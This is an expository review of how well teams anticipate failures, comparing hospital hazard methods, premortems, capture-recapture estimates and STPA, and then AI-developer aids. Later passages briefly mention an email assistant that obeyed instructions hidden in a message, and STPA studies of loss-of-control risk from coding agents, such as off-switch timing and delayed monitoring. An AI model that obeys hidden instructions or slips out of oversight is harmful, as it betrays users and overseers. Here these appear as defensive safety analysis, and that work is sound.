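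The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the HFMEA group 72. Two researchers separately judged which risks appeared on both lists and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They then added a category for partial matches and discussed their differences. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 fully matched a risk on the other list, 11 partly matched one and 33 had no match. Of the HFMEA risks, 16 matched fully, 14 matched partly and 42 had no match. The match counts differ slightly between the lists because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as a single item.

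Serious risks were at least as likely to be missed as trivial ones. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 fully matched a hazard on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the danger of losing track of patients who miss an appointment.

Both lists also overlapped little with the problems the service already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but neither group said much about it. The diagram covered only what the service controlled, so it stopped at the point where patients moved from one organisation to another. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the procedure, and then left it out of the results. Neither group mentioned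 hygiene or needle safety, although staff at the clinics take blood.

Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Car owners and mechanics similarly gave little weight to the branches missing from Fischhoff's fault trees.

Potts and colleagues conclude that HFMEA is the more effective of the two methods, but their experiment can't really show this. The HFMEA group had about three times as long and was made up of different people. With only one group per method, the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of who was in the group.

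Shebl and colleagues had earlier compared two teams using the same method. The teams, from two hospitals in the same English trust, each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They mapped the process in much the same way and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 (34%) were on both lists. For comparison, in the warfarin study, if a partial match counts as half, HFMEA found 37% of the SWIFT risks and SWIFT found 32% of the HFMEA risks.

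So two teams using the same method disagreed about as much as two teams using different ones. These are only two studies, but they suggest that who does the analysis may matter more than which method they use. They are also a reason to be cautious about experiments that compare methods using only a few teams for each, such as the torpedo experiment, in which the premortem did better.

### Estimating what nobody listed

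Two independent lists of failures make it possible to estimate how many failures are on neither list. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count animals. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch some more. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

For hazards, the first list supplies the tags and the second is the new catch:

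total = (first list × second list) / items on both

In the warfarin study, counting each partial match as half a match gives about 22.75 shared risks (the average of 22.5 from one list and 23 from the other). The estimated total is then 61 × 72 / 22.75, or about 193. Potts and colleagues correct for small samples and get 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so an estimated 80 are on neither.

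This figure depends heavily on what counts as a match. Counting every partial match in full gives a total of about 151 risks, with 47 unlisted, while counting none of them gives about 266, with 150 unlisted. Two researchers who knew the service well agreed only moderately at first, so the number of unlisted risks is probably somewhere between 50 and 150.

Even that estimate may be too low. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Suppose a system has 200 hazards, and each team finds 60% of the 100 easy ones but only 5% of the 100 hard ones. Each team will then list 65 hazards, and about 36 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 117. Together the teams have listed 94 different hazards, so they will think they have missed about 23, when they have missed 106.

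A blind spot that both teams share is the extreme case, because a hazard that neither team can see has no effect on the calculation at all. Needle safety at the warfarin clinics may be one example. (The error can also go the other way. If two methods direct people to different parts of a system, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.)

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied the formula to a British defence project in which two companies competed for the same contract. Halfway through, the companies had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, excluding those from some optional features that the ministry later dropped. The formula gave an estimated total of about 68, of which the companies had together found 56. At the end, they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and had together found 46 of an estimated 47.

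The companies may have found a smaller share of the hazards than the near-complete result suggests. The estimated number of hazards had fallen by about 21, and a different auditor had matched the lists the second time. The companies were also working to the same requirements and safety standard, and both used checklists, so their lists may have become more alike without becoming more complete. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can overstate completeness. If one team does a cursory job and lists only the obvious hazards, the other team will have found them all, and its list will be complete according to the formula.

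Some of the gaps were very ordinary. One company had listed excessive vibration but not poor ventilation, and the other had done the opposite. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed, but for two hazards, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials, explained much of the disagreement about severity.

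The release lead could try the formula by splitting her team of eight into two groups of four. If one group lists 14 failure modes and the other 12, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 28, of which the groups have listed 20. She should treat the remaining eight as a minimum, since people who built the same product together are likely to miss the same failure modes.

### Lists against real incidents

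Comparing a list with known failures is a better test than comparing it with another list. Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic teams' lists with known failures. Three more studies made this kind of comparison in radiotherapy departments: Gilmore and Rowbottom's, *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015), and *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024).

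| Study | Process | Failure modes listed | Incidents compared | Incidents not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 50 by each of two teams | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of high-precision radiotherapy | 63 | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 36 | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | External radiotherapy | 23 | 133 | 42 (32%) |

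The miss rates are remarkably similar, given that the lists range from 23 items to 63. Engineers may do a little better. Caseley and colleagues cite tests of HAZOP, a method that goes through a plant item by item with set prompts, in which it identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. (The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports much closer agreement between expert HAZOP teams, but without publishing its data.)

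Yang and colleagues give a miss rate of 17%. They added the 13 missed failures to the 63 on the FMEA list and divided 13 by 76. But 43 of those 76 had not appeared in any incident report, so this calculation treats unreported failures as FMEA successes. A release team wants to know what share of the things that go wrong will be on its list, so the right denominator is the 33 reported failures, which gives a miss rate of 39%.

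Kornek and colleagues' figure also looks less impressive on closer inspection. Of the 91 reports that matched the list, 68 were about the same failure mode, in which staff had left out, mislabelled or wrongly drawn a healthy organ in the treatment plan. Only 11 of the 23 listed modes had occurred, and the unexpected reports led the department to add 16 new ones. Counted by failure mode instead of by report, the original list covered 11 of the 27 modes that had occurred, or 41%. The reporting system may also have favoured the list, because staff could report an expected failure by pressing a button but had to open a new issue for anything else.

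In two of the studies, the teams failed to list incidents that had already happened. Shebl's incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams met in 2009. Yang and colleagues also used past reports. Staff at these established services could draw on years of experience, but a team that releases a new kind of AI system has no such experience. Kornek and colleagues' study is the only one of the four in which the team clearly made the list first and then waited to see what went wrong.

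In the antibiotic study, neither team had thought of omitted doses, which were the most common type of incident in the hospitals' records and made up seven of the nine unlisted incidents. At the cancer centre, six of the 13 unlisted incidents were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were cases in which staff had not taken a scheduled image. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that their discussions had concentrated on wrong actions and neglected delays and inaction.

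People asked how a step could fail tend to picture somebody doing it badly and overlook the possibility that nobody does it at all. The coding-agent team could make the same mistake by listing bad commands but not the possibility that an alert is never sent. As a simple remedy, Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest asking at each step what makes sure that it happens. This would not catch everything, since most of the failures that Kornek and colleagues added were wrong actions, such as outlining the tumour incorrectly or treating a patient from a duplicate file.

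The missed failures may matter less than the ones hazard analysis finds, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that the failures missed in their study were significantly less severe than those the analysis had listed. However, an earlier conference abstract on the same work, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that the department's incident system had rated three of the 13 missed failures as severe or critical. Kornek and colleagues found no difference in risk priority between the old failure modes and the new ones, but with 23 and 16 items and such arbitrary scores, they could have missed a real difference.

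Incident reports are a poor record of what goes wrong, so all these percentages are rough. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patients' records. A failure mode that never appears in the reports is also not necessarily a false alarm, because it may be rare or the hospital's safeguards may be working.

Watching people work reveals more problems than relying on their reports. Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, searched two decades of research on finding risks in surgery before they cause harm. Of 16,708 search results, 20 studies met their standards. In one of these, covering 211 operations, trained observers recorded 65 departures from normal per 100 operations, while staff reported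 7 on handwritten cards and 1 through the electronic system.

The reviewers conclude that direct observation is the best method now available, and note that every surgical study using a form of HFMEA had combined it with observation. They also found that most studies reported little about how reliable or practical their methods were, so observation ranks first partly because there is little evidence for the alternatives. Two of the 20 studies were the lead reviewer's own, and one of those presented an observation tool. Still, the advice makes sense for the coding agent. Spending an afternoon watching people approve its commands could reveal habits that none of them would think to mention in a meeting.

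### Premortems at work

Nobody seems to have checked workplace premortems against later failures in this way. The published records mostly count items.

In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two premortems by their own six-member team. The team was designing a tablet that people with little computer experience could borrow from a library and use to reach a human tutor. In an hour and a half, the team came up with 17 possible failures in the premortem on the tutoring session and 13 in the one on borrowing and returning the tablet, along with 33 solutions.

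Some of the failures took imagination to anticipate. The team had worked only with enthusiastic librarians, but it pictured one who made the tablet sound difficult. It also considered that borrowers might break the tablet and hide the damage.

The team judged 15 of the solutions to be new to all of them. They give no such count for the 30 failures, so it is unclear how many of those someone had already thought of. There was no second team using another method. Elizabeth Veinott, who has run several of the premortem experiments, led the sessions and co-wrote the paper.

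Bettin and colleagues make a good case for using a premortem early in a design, when the list of components that FMEA needs doesn't exist yet. They also say that a premortem can't guarantee completeness and should not replace slower methods where failure is dangerous. They had already borrowed something from hazard analysis by holding separate premortems for different stages of use.

The largest record comes from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a paper by a group of US Department of Energy contractors, covers 39 premortems over almost eight years. In sessions of about three hours, participants identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per session, ranging from 11 to 60. The contractors' own task team judged the results and recommended the method as a best practice.

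The paper's main evidence is that 313 of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, or 74%, came from premortems. The other 26% came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity. Because the premortem always came first, its share includes all the obvious risks, and the reviews could only add what was left. The reviews might also have supplied 74% if they had come first. A fair comparison would have reversed the order for half of the projects.

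The paper also says that the premortem finds risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but it gives no figures for any other technique. Premortems on projects took an average of 3.5 minutes per risk, excluding time spent on solutions. The SWIFT group at the warfarin service took about two minutes per risk. SWIFT isn't necessarily faster, and risks per minute is a poor measure for comparing the two, because a risk to a nuclear construction project may be a much bigger item than a risk to a clinic appointment.

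To judge quality, EFCOG compared how serious the two sets of risks were. In both, 6% were events beyond anyone's control, 13% were high risks, 41% moderate and 40% low. EFCOG concluded that the methods were equally good at finding major risks. But lists of 313 and 112 risks are unlikely to match to the percentage point in all four categories, and the paper may have printed the same chart twice.

EFCOG does not recommend relying on the premortem alone. It also suggests including a "wild card" member from outside the project team who has broad experience and tends to challenge the status quo. Two teams' lists can differ greatly, so an outsider may well be more useful than another hour with the same people.

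Someone could still run the missing test using Savannah River's risk lists, which are dated before the work began. Some of those projects must have run into problems by now, and the test would count how many of those problems were among the 1,232 listed risks.

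## Studies of AI developers anticipating failures

The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses had years of incident reports. People who build AI systems often have no such record for their own product, and researchers know much less about how well they anticipate its failures. Most studies either ask developers what worries them or test an aid by counting the items developers list. No study seems to have checked a development team's list against what later went wrong, and no one appears to have run a controlled test of a premortem, mental contrasting or if-then plans with AI developers.

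### Failures of imagination

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, began asking authors to write about the possible harms of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read the statements in 35 of that year's papers and found many of them thin. One team wrote that if their method failed in extreme circumstances, it would confuse engineers but have no bad consequences for society. Others thought that only malicious users or careless engineers could cause harm, or that theoretical work was exempt. A few teams did better, including one that identified the crowd workers who label data by hand as people who might lose out.

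Boyarskaya and colleagues take their diagnosis from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who blamed bad forecasts on failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster's picture of the future is too limited to include what actually happens. Their example is the sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built these programs to assess product reviews, and other people later used them to predict suicidal intent, which someone testing a program on product reviews would have had little reason to foresee.

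Boyarskaya and colleagues distrust the usual remedy, a checklist, because general checklists ignore differences between systems and may limit what people imagine to what is already on the list. Similarly, people who were shown fault trees with branches removed in Fischhoff's study overlooked much of what was missing.

The diagnosis is a conjecture, though, that 35 statements can't establish. A short list of failures may mean that people couldn't think of more, or that they preferred not to write them down. An author who wants a paper to look good has a reason to leave out a harm she has thought of, and some of the statements read like sales pitches. Klein's premortem story about the slow algorithm has the same ambiguity.

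Designers rely heavily on imagination when they have neither a working model nor users. *fAIlureNotes* (2023), which presents a tool for finding the limits of image-recognition models, describes a product designer who read science fiction to help him think of ways an AI model could fail. Other designers had a person act as the AI.

### What developers know and what they do about it

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build products on AI models that others trained. They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

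The developers worried about data, the model's behaviour and misuse, and were generally well aware of what could go wrong. Their preparation was much weaker. It varied greatly between developers and was often inadequate at the start, when they were planning the product and choosing a model. They mostly blamed a lack of concrete guidance.

If that is right, many developers have less trouble imagining failures than preparing for them. But it is easier to be aware of a kind of failure than to find a specific failure mode. A developer on the coding-agent team could worry about data leaks without noticing that the agent copies personal data into log files that contractors can read. The study also relies largely on developers' own accounts, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about AI failures are probably more aware of them than most. Gao and colleagues excluded safety-critical industries,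 where stricter methods are already compulsory.

Without guidance, some developers invent their own precautions. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examines security among developers who use AI coding assistants. Some restricted what the assistant could do, reviewed its changes one at a time, or asked it what security problems remained once the program worked. The paper reports that these habits were effective, but less experienced developers mostly had none. Asking about remaining problems once the program works is close to an if-then plan ("If the program works, then I will ask what is still insecure") and would be easy to test as one.

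### Four aids

Researchers have built several aids to help developers anticipate harm. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, and Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tested software. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, drew up a set of charts, and Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, had students explore past incidents. (The Farsight team is not the Wang and colleagues who pooled the studies of MCII.)

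| Study | Who took part | Comparison | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 42 Google employees | Random assignment to one of two versions of the software or a written guide | Number, likelihood and severity of harms listed | Seven raters, four of them authors, who did not know which aid each person had used |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 students and researchers | The same people before and after | Ratings of their own risk-assessment plans | The participants |
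| Saxena and colleagues | The researchers, using six case studies | None | Risk factors that the charts brought out | The researchers |
| Feffer and colleagues | Students in one university course | The same people before and after | Awareness of AI harms | The students |

Only the Farsight study had a control group.

### Farsight

Farsight works alongside the program where people write prompts, or instructions, for a language model. It shows news stories about AI incidents that resemble the prompt, and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, people who might be affected, and harms. The full version lets users explore and edit these suggestions in a branching diagram, which Farsight Lite doesn't have.

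AI developers seem to need something like a structured exercise in anticipating obstacles. While designing Farsight, Wang and colleagues consulted ten people at Google who wrote prompts. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of the six usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

In the experiment, each person first spent up to ten minutes alone listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a program for detecting abusive text, with help from Farsight, Farsight Lite or a guide that combined a Microsoft worksheet with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, everyone spent another ten minutes alone on an article summariser. Having no help in this last round is a strength of the design, because harms suggested by the software during the task couldn't inflate its measured effect.

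On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last round than in the first, and people who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero. They should also have compared the groups directly, because a statistically significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in another don't show that the two changes differ significantly. A gap this large is probably real, but the guide may have caused some of it. Three of its 14 users stood out for listing fewer harms in the last round, and Wang and colleagues suspect the guide had tired them.

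The average ratings of likelihood and severity did not change significantly in any group. This could be a good result if people listed more harms after using Farsight, because it would mean they had not padded their lists with trivial ones. For example, if someone lists six harms before using Farsight, two of them serious, and nine afterwards, three of them serious, the average severity is about the same but they have identified one more serious harm.

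The ratings are too unreliable to show whether the extra harms were as good as the earlier ones or somewhat worse. Three raters scored each harm, and they barely agreed. For example, when one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the raters scored the likelihood at 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Across all the harms, the kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, compared with 0.48 for the two researchers who matched the warfarin risks. Random disagreement doesn't push an average up or down, but it makes a real change hard to detect, especially with 14 people in a group.

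Article summarisers have since become common products, so someone could now compare the 2024 lists with the failures those products have had, instead of relying on the ratings.

Farsight also changed how people searched for problems. In the first round, most started from how the feature might break, for instance by producing a wrong summary. Later, more of them started from who would use it and for what, and they thought more about bystanders and high-stakes uses. Engineers may well neglect these, but considering them is partly a different task from finding failure modes. If the coding-agent team writes "A clinic can't treat a patient because her record has vanished," it knows whom to protect but still has to find out how the agent might delete the record.

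Some participants found the exercise upsetting because Farsight listed harms without suggesting what to do about them. One worried that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it on this exercise instead of on something more useful. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources. They did not measure whether anyone changed a product, and the premortem experiments by Gandhi and colleagues are a reason not to assume that anyone did.

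### Transferring past incidents to a new product

Farsight's users gave its incident stories lower ratings than its other features, partly because some stories had little to do with their prompts. Farsight chooses stories by how closely their text resembles the prompt. RiskLens is an attempt to choose better. Tang and colleagues collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products, and had the language model GPT-4o describe each one by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. The program then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

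score = σ(b + β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, and its β is the weight the program learned for that feature. The s measures how similar the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest of the eight weights, 1.178, and the way people interact with the product has the smallest, 0.489. A match on technology would raise an incident's score from 0.20 to about 0.45, while a match on interaction would raise it only to about 0.29.

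The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a language model writes a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product. The user must then judge whether the conditions behind the old failure exist in the new product, or whether a safeguard would prevent it.

For a digital wallet called Fryda, the program chose a case in which users of Character AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. Wallets and chatbots both hold private information but otherwise have little in common, so a team designing a wallet might never have looked at chatbot incidents.

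Tang and colleagues compared the incidents RiskLens chose with those chosen by a simpler program that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice as more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). The figure was 85.3% for products from the following twenty months, so the method did not go out of date quickly.

But GPT-4o, which judged the pairs, had also produced the relevance scores from which RiskLens learned its weights. The win rate therefore partly reflects how well RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's scoring. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs, and a second verified those judgements, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. That is reassuring, though people outside the project would have been better judges.

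After talking to users, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the win rate rose to 91.4%. They had also revised GPT-4o's judging instructions to reflect the same users' concerns, so the two win rates aren't comparable.

The new weights are a little worrying for anyone building a new kind of system, because they give a failure's mechanism less than half as much weight as the setting in which the product runs (0.356 against 0.839). For example, if an email assistant once obeyed instructions hidden in a message, the coding-agent team should read about that case because the same mechanism could work through a customer's records, even though the products otherwise have little in common.

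In the user study, 21 people with some AI experience each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, then used RiskLens and revised the diagram if they wanted to. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities, including completeness and confidence. However, people usually think a plan is better when they have just spent time improving it, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group or independent ratings of the plans. One participant said that reading the sources made a decision "feel more defensible", but that doesn't show the decision was more accurate.

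Their data would allow a much stronger test. They had collected 9,688 of the products by October 2024, and some have presumably failed in public since. Researchers could look for those failures among the 1,688 incidents added later, then check whether RiskLens, using only the older incidents, would have ranked a similar failure in its top five.

### Warning signs and a class exercise

Saxena and colleagues used past cases differently, to derive general warning signs. They studied 774 cases: 261 in which AI had caused harm, and 513 other uses of AI. They looked for "AI mismatches", where a task needs better performance than a model can realistically deliver. For example, a transcript with a few wrong words is still useful for voicemail but may not be for a court. They arranged the warning signs in seven charts on which a team can place an idea before writing code.

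Some of this needs only arithmetic. If the coding agent runs 2,000 commands a week and picks the right database 99.9% of the time, it will pick the wrong one about twice a week. That may be acceptable for reading records, but it is far too often for deleting them.

Saxena and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse, so their charts are not designed to reveal the danger of instructions hidden in a customer's records. They improved the charts with comments from almost thirty outside academics, data scientists and designers, then tried them on six case studies. The case studies can show that the charts help people make sense of a case, but not that a team without the charts would have missed the problem.

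Feffer and colleagues argue that developers repeat old failures because they don't know about them. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. The Google case was famous, though, so Meta's engineers could have known about it and still not tested for it, which would fit what Gao and colleagues found.

The class exercise took 80 minutes. Each student looked through ten incidents in the AI Incident Database and answered questions about one of them. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Afterwards, the students understood better how large and severe AI harms can be, and felt more urgency about making AI safe. However, they had chosen to take a course on AI and society, and they answered the last questionnaire within three days. Feffer and colleagues regard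 awareness as a first step towards imagining new harms. They did not ask the students to predict how an unfamiliar system would fail, which would have tested whether the students could imagine new harms.

### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Its premise is that accidents in complex systems often happen even though no part has broken. Analysts using STPA look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous to give or to withhold in the circumstances, whereas those using FMEA examine how each step or part could fail.

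*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of hazard analysis. The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with arrows for commands and feedback. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to not give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

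For the coding agent, one loss would be that a customer permanently loses data. On the diagram, a reviewer controls the agent by approving its commands, the agent controls the database, and the engineer on duty can switch the agent off. The four questions about switching it off might produce these answers:

- Nobody switches the agent off while it is deleting live records.
- The engineer switches it off halfway through a data move, which leaves some records in each database.
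- She switches it off after the nightly backup has copied the damage over the last good version.
- She switches it off for ten minutes, after which it restarts and carries on deleting.

The agent's off switch works in all four cases. The hospital teams neglected the first question, which STPA requires people to ask about every command. In the last stage, the team would ask why nobody had switched the agent off. Perhaps its logs reach the engineer fifteen minutes late, so her screen still shows the agent working normally.

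Researchers have only recently applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable models. In 2025 Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a published scenario in which a company does research with an AI agent that may not be trustworthy, and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Testing this would require a second team to analyse the same scenario without STPA.

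Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary company that uses coding agents internally. They based it on real companies' public documents, in which they found a named role with the authority to widen an AI system's use but none with the authority to narrow it. This closely resembles the item on the coding-agent team's list about an engineer who could see the trouble but was not allowed to switch the agent off. They also concluded that delays in monitoring can make a correct response useless, and that safeguards can weaken gradually as people's routines change.

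Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have arrangements they haven't published. They also expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards, as is normal for methods of this kind. The two hospital teams that shared only a third of their items show how much the results can depend on the team. Nobody seems to have compared the lists of two teams applying STPA to the same AI system.

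Most of the other evidence also consists of worked examples. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA for AI systems and includes three case studies and a trial with graduate students, which served mainly to improve the instructions. The most encouraging result is from a Google pilot that Mylius cites, on the reliability of an online service. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Real incidents are the right standard, but Google was judging its own pilot, and connections between defects and incidents are easy to see in hindsight.

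If part-time means half-time, the pilot took about 870 hours, compared with four hours for a short premortem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the effort STPA requires, rather than its value, as the main obstacle to its use, and presents a tool in which a language model does much of the analysis. Effort may be the main obstacle in aviation, where engineers have used STPA widely, but nobody has yet measured the method's value for AI developers.

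### Why teams don't do it

A method can only help teams that adopt it. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight of the 37 people they approached. The eight worked on or taught about complex systems, most of them in industry or consulting. Two asked to see the questions beforehand to make sure they were allowed to answer, because admitting that you knew of a risk can create legal liability.

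Liability also discourages hazard analysis. Some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that they can't be blamed later for having known about them. Formal methods are mostly used in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people see hazard analysis as slow and get little reward for doing it.

Interviewees also described problems with time, training and tools. One had tried a new method at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another complained that the work never ends because the system changes before the review is finished. A consultant described a client that had trouble training and supporting its staff in STPA. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, in one case because the company refused to pay for specialised software.

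Who takes part may matter more than the software. One team left its designer out of conversations about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The hospital comparisons suggest this was a mistake, since different people find different failures.

One interviewee had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had reported as possible later occurred. This gives people a good reason to speak up. It also produces a record of predictions matched with real failures, which is exactly what researchers lack. (It gives employees a small reason not to fix the problem, too.)

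The study can't establish how common these obstacles are, because it relied on eight interviews, mostly with people the researchers knew. Tight schedules would hinder STPA much more than a premortem, while fear of liability could make people leave things out of either exercise.

### The missing experiment

Several publications recommend premortems to AI developers without testing them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) did so in advice to a US government commission. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* adds a useful step. After people imagine that their project has failed and write down how, they consider how the histories of related designs might repeat themselves in their own.

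Work on mental contrasting with if-then plans (MCII) has had a different focus. *Breaking Negative Cycles* (2026) reports that designers have built MCII into digital tools, and that one workplace tool made people's goals clearer. Such a tool could help a developer who keeps putting off her tests, but it doesn't help her work out what to test for.

The closest substitutes for studies of AI developers are the torpedo experiment with managers and engineers and a study of premortems with game developers, the latter without a control group. AI developers are engineers too, so there is no obvious reason why a premortem should work much better or worse for them. They differ more in the systems they build, which can fail in ways that none of the participants have seen.

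Farsight's design would suit a proper test of premortems. In the middle round, one group could do a premortem while another simply lists risks. Both groups would then list risks for a new product, which should be a real one whose failures the researchers know and the participants don't. The study would need more than 14 people per group, since that number gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.06 standard deviations or larger. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would require about 63 people per group.

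### When the failure is new

In a hypothetical failure unlike any before it, a customer asks the coding agent to remove tables that nobody has used for a year. One of them holds the log of who approved which command. A tired reviewer approves the deletion, and when a billing error turns up a month later, nobody can trace it.

A premortem gives the team no new facts about the system, so they find this failure only if someone present already knows the relevant facts and connects them. An engineer who knows where the log is stored might do so, especially after the release lead tells the team to assume the agent has been a disaster.

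By assumption, an incident database does not contain this case, but it may contain a similar one, such as a cleaning script that deleted the security records of the system it was cleaning. A search by text similarity would probably return incidents involving other coding agents first, and the useful case might be far down the list. Somebody would then have to recognise that the approval log is the same kind of record. Past incidents help correct a team's sense of what is far-fetched, but they can also draw attention to whatever has been in the news.

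With STPA, analysts don't have to imagine the story. The approval log is feedback from the agent to the people who supervise it, so it should appear as an arrow on the diagram. In the last stage, the analysts ask how that feedback could go missing and what would happen if it did. This is the best reason to expect system models to help with new failures, but no study has shown that they do for AI systems. The result also depends on the diagram, as it did at the warfarin service. If the person who draws the coding agent's diagram thinks of the log as just another table, they won't draw the arrow, and the method won't prompt analysts to ask about missing feedback.

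Boyarskaya and colleagues quote an old dilemma that the consequences of a technology are hard to predict early on, when it is easy to change, and that by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. Before the release, the coding-agent team could move the log to a separate system in an afternoon. But at that stage the team has no incidents of its own to learn from, and its diagram shows how the designers expect people to use the agent. A second look after a month of real use, with a diagram of what reviewers and customers actually do, might find more than a longer meeting before the release.

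## Tests of AI models asked to anticipate failures

AI agents now do much of the planning and coding at companies that develop AI, and developers can ask a model for a premortem as often as they like. Researchers have tried similar exercises to get safer answers from models, better plans from agents, and lists of possible failures for people to use. The results for answers and plans are fairly good, especially when the instructions name the dangers to look for. Models have done worse at identifying the important questions on their own, which is what a developer would want from a premortem.

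Klein's social explanation hardly applies to a model, because a model has no colleagues it might offend. If a premortem helps a model, the likely reason is that it generates different text when asked to explain a failure presented as certain.

### Safer answers

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as premortem reasoning. Before answering a request, the model lists harms the answer could cause, works out their consequences and writes constraints to prevent them. It then answers within those constraints. If a customer asks the coding agent how to speed up a slow table, the agent might list the harm of her archiving records she still needs, and require its answer to mention a backup.

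The main test used 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, and three AI judges rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. With the method as a prompt, the average for Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, fell from 3.12 to 2.02. Telling the model to reason before answering lowered it to 2.91, and an explicit safety instruction lowered it to 2.39. Two other small models also did best with the method's list of harms, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain.

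Training the small models to list harms helped further. They first learned to imitate a larger model's example lists, which averaged 2.4 harms each, and were then rewarded for safe answers through reinforcement learning. Qwen-3-8B's average fell to 1.22, compared with 1.62 after similar training without the lists.

These scores measure only the final answers, not the quality of the lists of harms. A model could list three irrelevant harms and still answer more cautiously, and the reinforcement learning wouldn't correct the list because the reward depends only on the final answer. The InvThink team also compared training examples that reasoned forwards with examples that started from possible harms. They concluded that the reinforcement learning, not the direction of the reasoning, determined the balance between safety and helpfulness.

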